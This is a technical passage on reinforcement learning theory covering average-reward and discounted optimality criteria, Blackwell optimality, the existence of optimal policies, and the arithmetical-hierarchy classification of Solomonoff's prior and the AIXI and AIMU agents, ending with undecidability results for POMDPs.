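**The lower average** is the limit inferior of the running average U_m, which is the largest number L such that, for every ε > 0, U_m eventually stays above L − ε. For the doubling runs it is 1/3. It makes the agent cautious, as if an opponent could choose when in the far future to measure its performance. Given a choice between the doubling runs and a constant reward c, the agent takes the constant if c is above 1/3.

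**The upper average** is the limit superior, the highest level that the running average keeps coming back to. For the doubling runs it is 2/3, so the agent takes the runs unless c is above 2/3. This criterion is optimistic and permits very bad behaviour. One example from Bishop and colleagues alternates zeros and ones in runs of length 1!, 2!, 3!, 4! and so on. The running average is 0.79 after 33 steps, 0.17 after 153 and 0.85 after 873, and its swings widen towards 0 and 1, so the upper average is 1. An agent that followed this pattern would therefore count as optimal even if it could have earned 1 at every step.

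For costs, unlike rewards, Ross's upper average is the cautious choice. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the upper average for rewards, but it covers only finite problems and policies that depend only on the current state, for which the upper and lower averages are equal.

**Letting γ approach 1** is another option. We take geometric weights from the first step, multiply the discounted total by 1 − γ, and see where it goes. Bishop and colleagues give the relation that holds for any bounded sequence:

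lower average ≤ lower limit as γ → 1 ≤ upper limit as γ → 1 ≤ upper average

Hardy and Littlewood proved that if the discounted value converges as γ → 1, the average reward converges to the same limit. Discounting therefore can't produce a limit when the average oscillates, though it can make the oscillation much smaller. For the doubling runs, the discounted value keeps moving between about 0.497 and 0.503 as γ → 1. An agent that compares the runs with a constant reward gets a clear answer unless the constant lies in that range.

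The lower limit of the average reward can also differ from the lower limit of the normalized discounted reward as γ → 1. Suppose the reward is 0 from step k! to step 2·k! for every k, and 1 otherwise. The first limit is 1/2 and the second is 3/4. If the alternative is a constant reward of 0.6, an agent that maximizes the first limit chooses the constant reward, while an agent that maximizes the second chooses the original sequence.

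Fixing γ very close to 1 and optimising for that is also risky. In Ross's environment, leaving after n steps is worth 1/2 + γ^n/2 − γ^(2n), which is more than 1/2 once γ^n is below 1/2. An agent with γ = 0.99 leaves after 138 steps, gets 138 good steps and then earns nothing. A larger γ only delays this. As γ approaches 1, the optimal discounted value tends to 0.5625, which is higher than any policy's average reward, but the optimal policy's average reward is 0 for every γ below 1.

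A long but known lifetime can give another answer. In the earlier environment, first acting at step t brings a reward of 1 at each of the next t steps. With a known lifetime of m steps, the agent acts halfway through and averages about 1/2. With discounting and γ close to 1, it can get at most about 1/4. With an infinite lifetime, every policy averages 0. *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* (Renault, 2008) gives a continuous version of this example and distinguishes the value for a long known lifetime from what a single policy can guarantee for all long lifetimes. *Lack of Equality between Abel and Cesàro Limits in Discrete Optimal Control* (2020) constructs another problem in which the optimal average and the optimal discounted value have different limits.

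**Blackwell optimality** takes into account the finite losses that average reward ignores. A policy is Blackwell optimal if, for some γ_0 below 1, it is optimal for every discount factor γ between γ_0 and 1. Celebratio Mathematica reproduces the passage in which Blackwell describes treating the undiscounted problem as a limiting case of the discounted one.

Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare show what such a policy maximises. For a policy that depends only on the current state of a finite Markov decision process, the discounted total is

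g/(1 − γ) + b + (a remainder that vanishes as γ → 1)

where g is the average reward and b, the bias, is the total by which the rewards exceed or fall short of that average. (If the rewards keep cycling, b is itself a long-run average of the running total.) As γ approaches 1, any difference in g outweighs everything else. Among policies with the best g, the best b wins, and further terms break the remaining ties. An agent that earns nothing for five steps and 1 afterwards has g = 1 and b = −5. It loses to one that earns 1 from the start, with b = 0, although their averages are equal. It still beats a constant 0.9 for every γ above 0.979. Rewards of 1, 0 and rewards of 0, 1, followed by the same future, have equal g and b, and the next term favours the earlier reward.

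*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this ordering to language models that write out their reasoning. A Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest achievable chance of a correct answer and, among policies with that chance, gives the shortest responses.

The threshold γ_0 depends on the environment. It rises from 0.979 to 0.998 with 50 empty steps instead of five, so no fixed γ is high enough for all environments. There may also be no Blackwell-optimal policy. In the choice between the doubling runs and a constant 0.5, the discounted value of the runs keeps crossing 0.5 as γ approaches 1, so neither option stays optimal.

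### Which environments have an optimal policy

A Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal stationary policy, meaning one whose action depends only on the current state. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) explains Blackwell's argument, which starts from the fact that the discounted value of a stationary policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such functions are either identical or cross only finitely often. There are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, and one of them is optimal for each γ, so a single policy is optimal for every γ between the last crossing and 1.

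The Blackwell-optimal policy also has the best lower average. By the inequalities above, no policy's lower average can exceed the limit of the optimal discounted values, and this policy's average equals that limit. Mayr and Munday (2021), in *Strategy Complexity of Mean Payoff, Total Payoff and Point Payoff Objectives*, note that such policies are also optimal for the upper average and that one can be found in polynomial time.

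With finitely many states but infinitely many actions, there may be no policy that maximizes average reward. In an example of Renault's, the agent gets a reward of 0 at each step until it leaves its starting state. At each of these steps it picks a number x between 0 and 1/2. With probability x it moves to a state that gives a reward of 1 forever, and with probability x² to one that gives −1 forever. Using the same positive x at every step gives an average of (1 − x)/(1 + x), or 0.98 for x = 0.01. Smaller positive values of x give higher averages, but x = 0 gives 0, so no policy reaches the supremum of 1.

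Renault proved that ε-optimal policies still exist with finitely many states and any set of actions. For every ε, there is a single policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible at every sufficiently long lifetime. The same is true if the agent sees only signals about the state and may randomise, although no algorithm can find the best average in all such problems. For finite sets of actions and signals, *Blackwell optimality in Markov decision processes with partial observation* (2002) had already proved that some policy is ε-optimal for every γ close enough to 1.

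With countably many states, stationary policies are no longer enough. Ross gives an example that we can picture as a machine. At level i the machine earns i/(i + 1) per step, and an upgrade to level i + 1 takes one step that earns nothing. A deterministic stationary policy either stops upgrading at some level and averages less than 1, or upgrades at every step and averages 0. A policy averages 1 if it runs the machine for i steps at each level i before upgrading.

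A randomised stationary policy, which upgrades with probability 1/(i + 1), also averages 1. But Fisher and Ross (1968), in *An Example in Denumerable Decision Processes*, found a process whose optimal policy changes with time and beats every stationary policy, including randomised ones. Ross's report has a similar example, in which the agent receives a reward of −1 each time it visits a home state. Stationary policies can bring the mean time between visits arbitrarily close to 3 steps, but never to exactly 3. A policy that uses a sequence of increasingly good stationary policies, each for longer than the last, averages exactly −1/3 per step in the long run.

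Needing memory is not a problem in general reinforcement learning, but the amount needed can be substantial. Mayr and Munday show that if the goal is to maximise the probability that the lower average is at least 0, even an ε-optimal policy may need both a clock and a running total of its rewards.

*On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (2020) notes that some countable processes have no optimal policy of any kind. The waiting example becomes such a process if acting at step t brings a reward of 1 − 1/t at every later step instead of once. The supremum is still 1, and no policy reaches it. This environment is deterministic and computable, with two actions and rewards between 0 and 1, so it belongs to AIXI's class. Average reward therefore does not guarantee an optimal policy, even for an agent that knows its environment.

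The problem in this example is that acting is irreversible. Ross proved that if costs are bounded, each state has finitely many actions, and the agent can always return to its starting state, then an optimal policy exists even with countably many states. The agent follows a policy within some ε of the best average for a long time, returns to the start, follows a policy with a smaller ε for even longer, and so on. This works because average reward is unaffected by finite losses, including those from the earlier attempts and the returns. Ross also gives a condition that does not require a reset. If, for some sequence of discount factors approaching 1, the discount-optimal policies take a bounded expected time to reach one particular state from every other, then a stationary average-optimal policy exists and is a limit of these policies.

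### Learning and computing such policies

Recent work on learning from experience mostly studies finite processes in which the agent can recover from mistakes. It usually assumes that the process is weakly communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from some states that every policy eventually leaves for good. The best average reward is then the same from every starting state. *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process* (Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal, 2026) gave the first guarantees under this assumption for an agent that learns from one unbroken run, without resets or a simulator. Its value-based method finds a policy within ε of the best average in a number of steps that grows like 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

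Without recovery, the best average depends on where the agent starts. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* covers finite processes of this kind, in which a policy may end up in one of several separate groups of states. It reports that these processes had no earlier results for policy gradient methods, which are widely used and improve a policy by small adjustments.

Blackwell-optimal policies are harder to compute. According to *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025), the main method is to solve the discounted problem with γ above the threshold, and the running time of the known algorithms grows with 1/(1 − γ). Allamigeon and colleagues tightened the bounds on the threshold, but they also cite processes with n states in which 1/(1 − γ) must be on the order of 2^(n/3), which is about a billion for 90 states. They study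 two-player games, which include Markov decision processes as a special case, and finding a polynomial-time algorithm for these games remains an open problem. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) extends Blackwell optimality to agents that care about risk as well as expected reward.

An agent that has to learn the rewards faces a further difficulty, because Blackwell optimality depends on exact ties. Boone and Tuynman illustrate this with two policies, one with an average reward of 2 and the other with an average of 2 + θ, where θ is unknown and close to 0. The second policy is better if θ is positive, and the first is better if θ is negative. If θ is exactly 0, the averages tie and the first policy is better because its early reward is higher. No finite amount of noisy data can show that θ is exactly 0 rather than slightly above it.

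Their algorithm treats nearly equal averages as tied, and slowly shrinks the tolerance as data come in. In any finite process where every state is reachable from every other, the probability that it recommends a policy that is not Blackwell optimal tends to zero. But they proved that an algorithm can stop after finitely many steps and certify its answer at any chosen confidence level only if a single policy satisfies the optimality equations for both the average and the bias. The same condition applies even if the goal is only to find a policy with the best average.

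## Measuring how incomputable a policy is

The proof that an optimal policy exists gives no method for finding it, and AIXI has no such method because its optimal policy is incomputable. A program can still produce answers that converge to the right one for only some incomputable functions. The arithmetical hierarchy, which the logicians Stephen Kleene and Andrzej Mostowski invented independently in the 1940s, measures how far a problem is from being computable.

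### From the halting problem upward

The halting problem asks whether a given program ever stops. If it does, we can find out by running it, but if it doesn't, we wait forever. The program stops exactly when there is a number k such that it has stopped after k steps. A computer can check any single k, so the problem is hard only because k can be any number. The claim that the program runs forever means that for every k, it is still running after k steps. One k can refute this claim, but no finite number of checks can confirm it.

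Some questions combine both forms. Suppose a program runs a server that receives an endless series of requests. The server answers every request if, for every request n, there is a step k by which it has answered n. Watching the server never settles whether this is true, because it may still answer an old request and may ignore a future one.

The hierarchy counts such alternations. A set A of natural numbers is Σ_n if there is a computable test S for which

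x ∈ A exactly when ∃k_1 ∀k_2 ∃k_3 … S(x, k_1, …, k_n)

where ∃ means "there exists", ∀ means "for all", and the n quantifiers alternate. A set is Π_n if it has a formula of this kind that begins with ∀, and Δ_n if it is both Σ_n and Π_n. We can number programs and histories, so the definition covers questions about them too.

| Level | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ_1 | a program can decide it | Does this program stop within 1,000 steps? |
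| Σ_1 | ∃ | Does this program ever stop? |
| Π_1 | ∀ | Does this program run forever? |
| Δ_2 | both ∃∀ and ∀∃ | Does program A stop while program B runs forever? |
| Σ_2 | ∃∀ | Is there a time after which this server makes no more errors? |
| Π_2 | ∀∃ | Does this server answer every request? |
| Σ_3 | ∃∀∃ | Does one of infinitely many settings make this server answer every request? |

Neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind count as one, because a single number can encode a pair. Quantifiers with a known limit, such as "for some k below 1,000", don't count, because a program can check every case. Adding a quantifier that has no effect can turn any Σ_n or Π_n formula into either a Σ_(n+1) or a Π_(n+1) formula, so every Σ_n or Π_n set is also Δ_(n+1). Each level contains sets that no lower level contains.

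A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether any given program stops. With one, we could go through the server's requests one at a time and check whether a search for each answer would ever stop. We would eventually find any request the server ignores, but if it answers them all, our check never ends. The oracle removes the quantifier over answers from the question, but the quantifier over requests remains.

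Post's theorem generalizes this. A set is Σ_(n+1) exactly when some machine with an oracle for Σ_n problems halts on every member of the set and on nothing else. The Δ_2 sets are therefore those that a machine with a halting oracle can decide. To decide the server question, we would need a stronger oracle that solves the halting problem for machines with a halting oracle.

### How far an ordinary machine can get

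A function is limit computable if some program, given any input, produces an endless series of answers that converges to the right one. Leike and Hutter describe this as an anytime algorithm, because we can interrupt the program at any time and have a preliminary answer. For example, to find out whether program A stops while program B runs forever, we run both and guess "yes" whenever A has stopped and B is still running, and "no" otherwise, so the guess changes at most twice.

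The limit computable sets are exactly the Δ_2 sets. If a program's guesses settle on the right answer, that answer is "yes" exactly when every guess after some point is "yes", which is a Σ_2 condition. It is also "yes" exactly when every point is followed by another "yes" guess, which is a Π_2 condition.

Conversely, a Δ_2 set has one ∃∀ formula for membership and another for non-membership. At each stage, a program can find the smallest number that has passed every test so far as k_1 in either formula, and guess membership or non-membership according to which formula that is. Every wrong number eventually fails a test and a right one never does, so the guesses settle on the right answer.

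An ordinary machine therefore cannot approach anything above Δ_2. The server question is Π_2 but not Δ_2, so every program that keeps guessing will settle on the wrong answer, or never settle, for at least one server.

To place a real-valued function f in the arithmetical hierarchy, we ask whether f(x) exceeds a rational number q. If this question is Σ_1, f is lower semicomputable, meaning a program can produce rising estimates that eventually pass every q below f(x). If a program can produce falling estimates that converge to f(x), f is upper semicomputable, which corresponds to Π_1. With both kinds of estimate, we can approximate f(x) as closely as we like. *On the Arithmetic Complexity of the Bandwidth of Bandlimited Signals* (2022) states that a single real number is likewise computable exactly when it is both Σ_1 and Π_1.

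Leike and Hutter call f computable if a program can decide whether f(x) > q, which is too strict because of the case f(x) = q. Let f(p) be 2^(−k) if program p stops after k steps, and 0 if it never stops. Running p for k steps gives f(p) to within 2^(−k), but deciding whether f(p) > 0 would solve the halting problem. It is safer to call f Δ_n if "f(x) > q" and "f(x) < q" are both Σ_n questions. Then Δ_1 means computable to any accuracy, and Δ_2 means limit computable. Leike and Hutter note in the journal version of their work, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2017), that their results also hold under a slightly different definition.

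### Solomonoff's prior and its variants

AIXI's mixture ξ is an interactive version of Ray Solomonoff's 1964 prior for predicting sequences. This prior, M(x), is the probability that a universal machine prints a string beginning with x when it reads random bits as its program. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) found the levels of M and three variants. M_norm is M rescaled at each step so that the probabilities of the next symbol add up to one. M̄ counts only programs that print forever, and M̄_norm is M̄ multiplied by a constant so that its total probability is one.

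| Prior | Probability of a string x | Probability that y follows x |
|---|---|---|
| M | Σ_1, not Δ_1 | Δ_2, not Σ_1 or Π_1 |
| M_norm | Δ_2, not Σ_1 or Π_1 | Δ_2, not Σ_1 or Π_1 |
| M̄ | Π_2, not Δ_2 | Δ_3, not Σ_2 or Π_2 |
| M̄_norm | Δ_3, not Σ_2 or Π_2 | Δ_3, not Σ_2 or Π_2 |

M is lower semicomputable for the same reason as ξ, but it is not computable. If it were, a program could build a sequence by repeatedly estimating, to within 0.1, the probability that the next symbol is 1, then appending 0 if the estimate is above 0.5 and 1 otherwise. M gives each symbol chosen this way a probability of at most 0.6, so the first 100 symbols together have a probability below 10^(−22), and the probability keeps falling towards zero as the sequence grows. But the program that prints this sequence adds the same positive amount to M for every initial part of it, so the probability cannot fall to zero,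 which is a contradiction.

To predict, an agent needs the conditional probability M(xy)/M(x). We can estimate M(xy) and M(x) from below, but the ratio of the estimates may go up or down. Suppose the estimates are 0.01 for M(xy) and 0.02 for M(x), a ratio of 0.5. If we find more programs that print x but not xy, the estimate of M(x) may rise to 0.04, and the ratio drops to 0.25. If we then find programs with weight 0.02 that print xy, the estimates rise to 0.03 and 0.06, and the ratio is 0.5 again. Since M(x) is positive, the ratio converges, so the conditional probability is limit computable.

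The journal version includes a short proof by Tom Sterkenburg that the conditional probability is not lower semicomputable. If it were, a program could extend a string until it confirmed that M gives a probability above 1/2 to the next symbol being 0, and then append 1. The search always succeeds, because after enough zeros in a row M gives another zero a probability above 1/2. Repeating this produces a computable sequence in which M gives the actual next symbol a probability below 1/2 infinitely often. This contradicts Solomonoff's proof that M's predictions become accurate on every computable sequence.

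If M_norm were lower semicomputable, it would also be computable. Its probabilities for strings of the same length add up to 1, so we could get falling estimates of any string's probability by subtracting the rising estimates for all the others from 1.

M̄ requires an extra quantifier because only programs that never stop printing count towards it. A program counts towards M(x) if there is a step by which it has printed x. It counts towards M̄(x) only if, for every n, there is also a step by which it has printed n more symbols. This second condition has the same form as the question about the server.

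Let a_n be the total weight of the programs that print x and at least n more symbols. As n grows, a_n falls towards M̄(x), but we can only estimate each a_n from below. So M̄(x) ≥ q exactly when, for every n and every rational q′ < q, there is an estimate of a_n above q′, which is a Π_2 condition. (Leike and Hutter's formula has M̄(x) > q, which fails if every a_n is above q but their limit is exactly q.)

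They also constructed a universal machine for which M̄ is not limit computable. Their proof works for any Π_2 problem, such as the server question. Let program p_n print n + 1 ones and a zero, then run server n and print another zero each time the server answers the next request. Then p_n prints forever exactly when server n answers every request.

The universal machine runs p_n if its input is n + 1 ones followed by a zero. It also runs every program of an ordinary universal machine in two versions, one of which swaps zeros and ones in the output. These pairs contribute equally to the string of n + 1 ones and a zero and to the string of n + 1 zeros and a one. The M̄-probabilities of the two strings therefore differ by 2^(−n−2) if server n answers every request, and are equal otherwise. Estimates of M̄ that converged would settle whether each server answers every request, which is impossible.

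With a halting oracle, we could compute each a_n to any accuracy and approach M̄(x) from above. The ratio of two such estimates converges to the conditional probability, as it does for M, but here computing the estimates requires the oracle, so the conditional probability is Δ_3.

For prediction, M_norm is therefore a better way than M̄ to deal with the missing probability. It never assigns a string less probability than M does, so it predicts just as well, and it is still limit computable. Removing the programs that stop printing, as M̄ does, makes the predictor impossible to compute even in the limit.

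### From the value to a policy

Write V*(ha) for the value of taking action a after history h and acting optimally from then on. Leike and Hutter proved two rules that convert the level of V* into the level of a policy:

- If V* is Δ_n, there is an optimal policy that is Δ_(n+1).
- If V* is Δ_n, then for every ε > 0 there is an ε-optimal policy that is Δ_n.

**Optimal policies.** If V* is Δ_n, then the condition "V*(ha) > V*(hb)" is Σ_n, because it holds exactly when there is a rational number q with V*(ha) > q and V*(hb) < q. Both of those conditions are Σ_n, and the extra "there is" merges with the quantifiers they begin with. "V*(ha) ≥ V*(hb)" is the negation of "V*(hb) > V*(ha)", so it is Π_n.

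The policy can break ties by ranking the actions in any fixed order. It then takes action a exactly when a is strictly better than every action ranked above it and at least as good as every action ranked below it. This rule combines finitely many Σ_n and Π_n conditions, all of which are Δ_(n+1), so the policy is Δ_(n+1).

The extra level comes entirely from ties between actions. Without ties, the policy would take a exactly when a is strictly better than every other action, which is a Σ_n condition. A Σ_n policy is also Π_n, and therefore Δ_n, because it rejects a exactly when it takes one of the finitely many other actions. When ties are possible, estimates of two values may keep getting closer without ever showing whether the values are equal or slightly different.

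A cleverer way of breaking ties between equally good actions can't always avoid the problem, as an invented example shows. The environment shows the agent the text of a randomly chosen program p, one symbol at a time, and the agent then goes left or right. Going left gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. Going right gives the same reward with probability 1/2 + 2^(−k) if p stops after k steps and prints "right", 1/2 − 2^(−k) if p stops after k steps and prints "left", and 1/2 otherwise.

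The values are computable, since running p for k steps gives the probability to within 2^(−k). If some optimal policy were computable too, we could write a program p that computes which direction the policy chooses when given p's text, and then prints the opposite direction. The direction that p prints is strictly better, so the policy would not be optimal. Every optimal policy in this environment is therefore incomputable, however it breaks ties.

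**ε-optimal policies.** If V* is Δ_n, a machine with an oracle for Σ_(n−1) problems can compute it to any accuracy (for n = 1, it needs no oracle). The machine estimates each action's value to within δ and takes the action with the highest estimate, whose true value is at most 2δ below the best. In the example, running p for ten steps is enough for δ = 0.001, so the agent never has to find out whether p would stop later. The policy needs no stronger oracle than the values do, so it is Δ_n.

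Leike and Hutter's proof bounds the loss from a single action, but these losses can add up. Suppose that with geometric discounting and γ = 0.99, the agent can choose a reward of 1 or 0.5 at every step. Choosing 0.5 once lowers the value by 0.005, because the next step carries 1% of the remaining weight, but choosing it every time lowers the value by 0.5.

A tolerance that shrinks over time, as in the earlier argument for infinitely many actions, fixes the proof. Estimating values at step t to within ε/2^(t+2) is enough. The policy stays at the same level because the tolerance depends only on the length of the history. In the journal version, Leike and Hutter point out that ε may shrink at any computable rate without raising the level.

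*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that AIXI with discounting is not limit computable, but that an ε-optimal version is.

### Why the lifetime has to be an input

This classification is not useful for one fixed lifetime. In the earlier count with two actions, two percepts and three steps, a policy is a table of 21 actions, and some program contains the optimal table. The optimal policy is therefore computable, even for AIXI, although we may have no way to tell which of the 2^21 possible tables is right. Similarly, if we ask whether one particular program stops, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the correct answer.

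Leike and Hutter therefore treat a fixed-lifetime agent as a function that takes the lifetime m and the history and returns an action. A single program then has to work for every m, so a finite table isn't enough. An agent that discounts an infinite future doesn't need this extra input, because its policy already covers infinitely many histories.

### Should an ideal agent be limit computable?

*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) lists computability among the key concepts behind Solomonoff induction, along with rationality, indifference and time consistency. Leike and Hutter hold, more specifically, that any ideal of a "perfect agent" must be limit computable, because an ideal that no ordinary machine can approximate would be useless as a guide to practical research.

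Researchers still use this standard. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs limit computable strategies for players who have to predict one another. Even if the players don't know the game at first, some of these strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. Wyeth and Hutter also mention better computability as a possible advantage of defining value in a way that treats missing probability as ignorance instead of death.

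Strictly requiring limit computability can exclude an agent for reasons that hardly affect its reward. An optimal policy may fail to be limit computable only because of ties between actions, even though, for any ε > 0, some limit computable policy comes within ε of the optimal value. It is more reasonable to apply the requirement to ε-optimal policies.

Meeting the standard also guarantees little in practice, because limit computability gives no error bound at any finite time. An answer that hasn't changed for a billion steps may change at the next one. If a program could also supply error bounds that shrink to zero, the function would be computable. For the halting problem, we can guess that a program runs forever and change the guess if it halts. These guesses converge, but the time they take to settle for all programs of up to n bits grows faster than any computable function of n. Otherwise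 we could compute how long to wait and solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

Convergence means that the chosen action for a given history eventually becomes right if the machine keeps computing. But an agent encounters each history at most once and has to act before the next percept arrives. If it has a fixed amount of computing time per step, it acts on preliminary answers throughout its life, and limit computability puts no bound on how bad those answers are.

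## Computing the policy when the environment is known

AIMU, the agent that knows its environment, is the easiest case. The environment is a lower semicomputable probability measure, so its probabilities can be computed to any accuracy by the same subtraction used for the rescaled prior M_norm. If the discount tails Γ_t are also computable, a program can find a policy for AIMU that is as close to optimal as we like.

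### Cutting off the future

Leike and Hutter cut off the future at the effective horizon. After a history that leads up to step t, the procedure is:

1. Choose ε.
2. Search for a step k at which Γ_k/Γ_t is below ε/2. The tail shrinks to zero, so there is such a step, and sufficiently accurate estimates will confirm it.
3. Run expectimax from step t to step k − 1 and ignore all later rewards, which could add at most ε/2 to the value.
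4. Take the action with the highest estimated value.

For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the ratio Γ_k/Γ_t is 0.9^(k−t) and has to fall below 0.005. Since 0.9^50 is 0.00515 and 0.9^51 is 0.00464, the search covers 51 steps at every age. With two actions and two percepts, the tree has 4^51 leaves, or about 5 × 10^30, so the policy is computable but no real computer could find it this way. The tree is far deeper with quadratic weights, where an agent of age t has to search about 199t steps ahead, and with near-harmonic weights, where the cut-off at age 10 is around step 10^200.

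The agent repeats the search at every step, but the errors from cutting off the future don't accumulate. Suppose the best plan at step t has an expected total of U before its cut-off. At the next step, the rest of that plan is still available and the new cut-off is no earlier. Rewards are never negative, so the new plan is worth at least as much as the rest of the old one. The value of the remaining plan shrinks to zero with the tail, so the agent collects at least U on average, which is within ε/2 of the best possible. The procrastinating agent with a constant horizon had no such guarantee because its weights never shrank.

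Rounding errors add up, but for γ = 0.9 they total at most ten times the loss at a single step, so estimating every value to within 0.00025 is enough. In general, the tolerance has to shrink over time, as in the repair to Leike and Hutter's proof above.

With a fixed lifetime m, the tree ends at step m and doesn't need to be cut off, so the optimal values are computable in both cases. By the conversion rules, in both cases ε-optimal AIMU is computable and exactly optimal AIMU is limit computable. The earlier example with the program that prints "left" or "right" shows that ties can make every exactly optimal policy incomputable.

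The method also works for some goals other than discounted reward. Suppose a machine reads an infinite history symbol by symbol and prints increasingly accurate approximations of the history's utility, each based only on the part read so far. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) uses the classic result that such a utility is uniformly continuous and that a program can compute how many steps determine it to within a given error. That number can replace the effective horizon. Average reward is not computable in this sense, because no finite part of a history restricts its value.

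### When the tail is not computable

If we can approximate the weights only from below, step 2 of the procedure fails. Our estimate of Γ_k can only rise, so we can never confirm that Γ_k is small.

Even knowing every weight exactly is not enough. Suppose we run all programs in rotation and list those that stop, in the order they stop. Let f(t) be the number of the t-th program listed, and set γ_t = 10^(−f(t)). Each weight is computable, and their sum is below 1/9. The environment is the earlier one, in which the agent receives a single reward of 1 the first time it acts.

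The agent should act when the remaining weights are all smaller than the current one. For example, if the list begins 7, 3, 12, the agent should not act at step 1, because the weight for program 3 is 10,000 times as large. At step 2 it should act only if programs 1 and 2 never stop. Acting too early or too late reduces the value by more than 0.8.

Suppose some program computed a policy within 0.8 of the optimal value at every history. We could then find out whether program n ever stops by looking for a step t at which this policy acts and f(t) is larger than n. Such a step always exists, because the smallest number still to be listed keeps growing. After step t, only numbers above f(t) join the list, so program n stops exactly when it is on the list by step t. This would solve the halting problem, so no program can compute such a policy.

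Leike and Hutter's result on AIMU assumes a computable discount function, and Leike also treats its tail as computable. The example shows that the result needs this second assumption. Leike and Hutter's overview of the agents' levels therefore makes AIMU seem more computable than it is, because it allows any lower semicomputable discount. Under that weaker assumption, the value can still be approximated by a ratio of two rising estimates, so an ε-optimal policy is limit computable. The summable sequences compared earlier all have computable tails if their parameters are computable.

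### Finitely many visible states

In a finite Markov decision process, ties between actions don't prevent us from computing an optimal policy if the probabilities, rewards and discount factor are rational. The values of a stationary policy solve a system of linear equations, so they are fractions, and the size of the input limits their denominators. Two different fractions with denominators up to D differ by at least 1/D². Once our estimates are accurate enough to resolve that gap, we can tell a tie from a small difference.

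Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, note that an optimal policy can be computed in polynomial time for a finite horizon, for discounted reward and for average reward. They proved that all three problems are P-complete, which means that parallel computing probably can't speed them up much, although it can when the transitions are deterministic. Graur, Sidford and Tu (2026), in *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, found faster exact algorithms for the discounted case by reducing it to two easier problems, approximating the optimal values and evaluating given policies.

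Whether a program can compute an optimal policy exactly depends on how we represent the inputs. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) assumes tables of rational numbers for some of its results. If the inputs are real numbers that a program can read only as a series of approximations, no program can always find an optimal action, even with one state and two actions. Suppose the actions have equal rewards and the program picks the first after reading finitely many approximations. It would make the same choice if the second action's reward were slightly higher, because the same approximations would fit that reward too. A program can still find an ε-optimal action by estimating both rewards to within ε/2 and picking the action with the higher estimate.

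### Hidden states and thresholds

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives a signal that may leave it uncertain about the state. A POMDP with finitely many states and rational probabilities is a computable environment, so we can approximate its discounted values by ignoring rewards far enough in the future. With a finite horizon, we can also decide whether some policy reaches a given value. According to Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

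With an infinite horizon, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that the threshold question is undecidable for discounted total reward, undiscounted total reward, average reward and the probability of avoiding certain states. They state in the abstract that the results also apply to the corresponding approximation problems, but this can't be true of discounted reward. The 2003 journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, limits the claim about approximation to undiscounted objectives.

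The proof starts from probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton reads a word one letter at a time and moves at random among finitely many states, with probabilities that depend on the letter. It accepts the word if it ends in one of the states designated as accepting. No algorithm can decide, for every such automaton, whether some word has an acceptance probability above 1/2. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2025) traces the first proof to Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda in 1969. It shows that the problem is undecidable even for one fixed automaton with seven states and a threshold of 1/7, where only the starting probabilities vary.

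Rote's proof uses the Post correspondence problem, which is also undecidable. We have a list of pairs of words and want a sequence of pairs whose first words, joined together, spell the same text as their second words. With the pairs (a, ab) and (ba, a), using each once in that order gives "aba" both times. Rote writes a as the digits 11 and b as 12, and reads the two texts v and w as decimals. Multiplying one matrix per pair produces the quantity

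10^(−2|v|)/99 − (0.v − 0.w)²

where |v| is the number of digits in v. It is positive when the texts are equal and negative when they differ. For "a" and "ab", the decimals are 0.11 and 0.1112, and the result is about −0.0000004. Rote then converts the matrices into probabilities, so that the acceptance probability exceeds the threshold exactly when the texts match.

To turn an automaton into a discounted problem, let the agent choose the letters without seeing the state. Letters give no reward. The agent can also stop, which gives a reward of 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state and −1 if not, and nothing afterwards. If the agent spells a word of n letters that the automaton accepts with probability p and then stops, its expected reward is γ^n(2p − 1), up to a constant factor. Never stopping gives 0. The optimal value is therefore above 0 exactly when some word has an acceptance probability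 above 1/2. (To keep rewards between 0 and 1, we can add 1 to each and halve the result, which moves the threshold to 1/2.)

Being able to approximate the value doesn't settle this question. If the only good word has 100 letters and an acceptance probability of 0.5 + 10^(−12), the optimal value for γ = 0.9 is about 5 × 10^(−17). At any fixed accuracy, an estimate near zero doesn't tell us whether the value is exactly zero. If the value is above zero, a sufficiently accurate estimate will show that, so the question "is the value above q?" is Σ_1. Under Leike and Hutter's stricter definition of "computable", these values would be incomputable.

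There is also no algorithm that computes exactly optimal AIMU for all finite POMDPs. For any program p, we can build two probabilistic automata, called "left" and "right", so that each accepts some word with probability above 1/2 exactly when p stops and prints that automaton's name. The agent first chooses which automaton to play. As in the earlier example, we can write p to print the opposite of whatever a given algorithm chooses, which makes the algorithm's choice wrong.

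In *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026) study models in which an adversary also chooses the transition probabilities within given limits. They report the same pattern for discounted expected reward and for conditional value-at-risk, which averages over the worst outcomes. It is unknown whether the discounted threshold question is decidable for two other ways of penalising risk, mean-variance and entropic risk.

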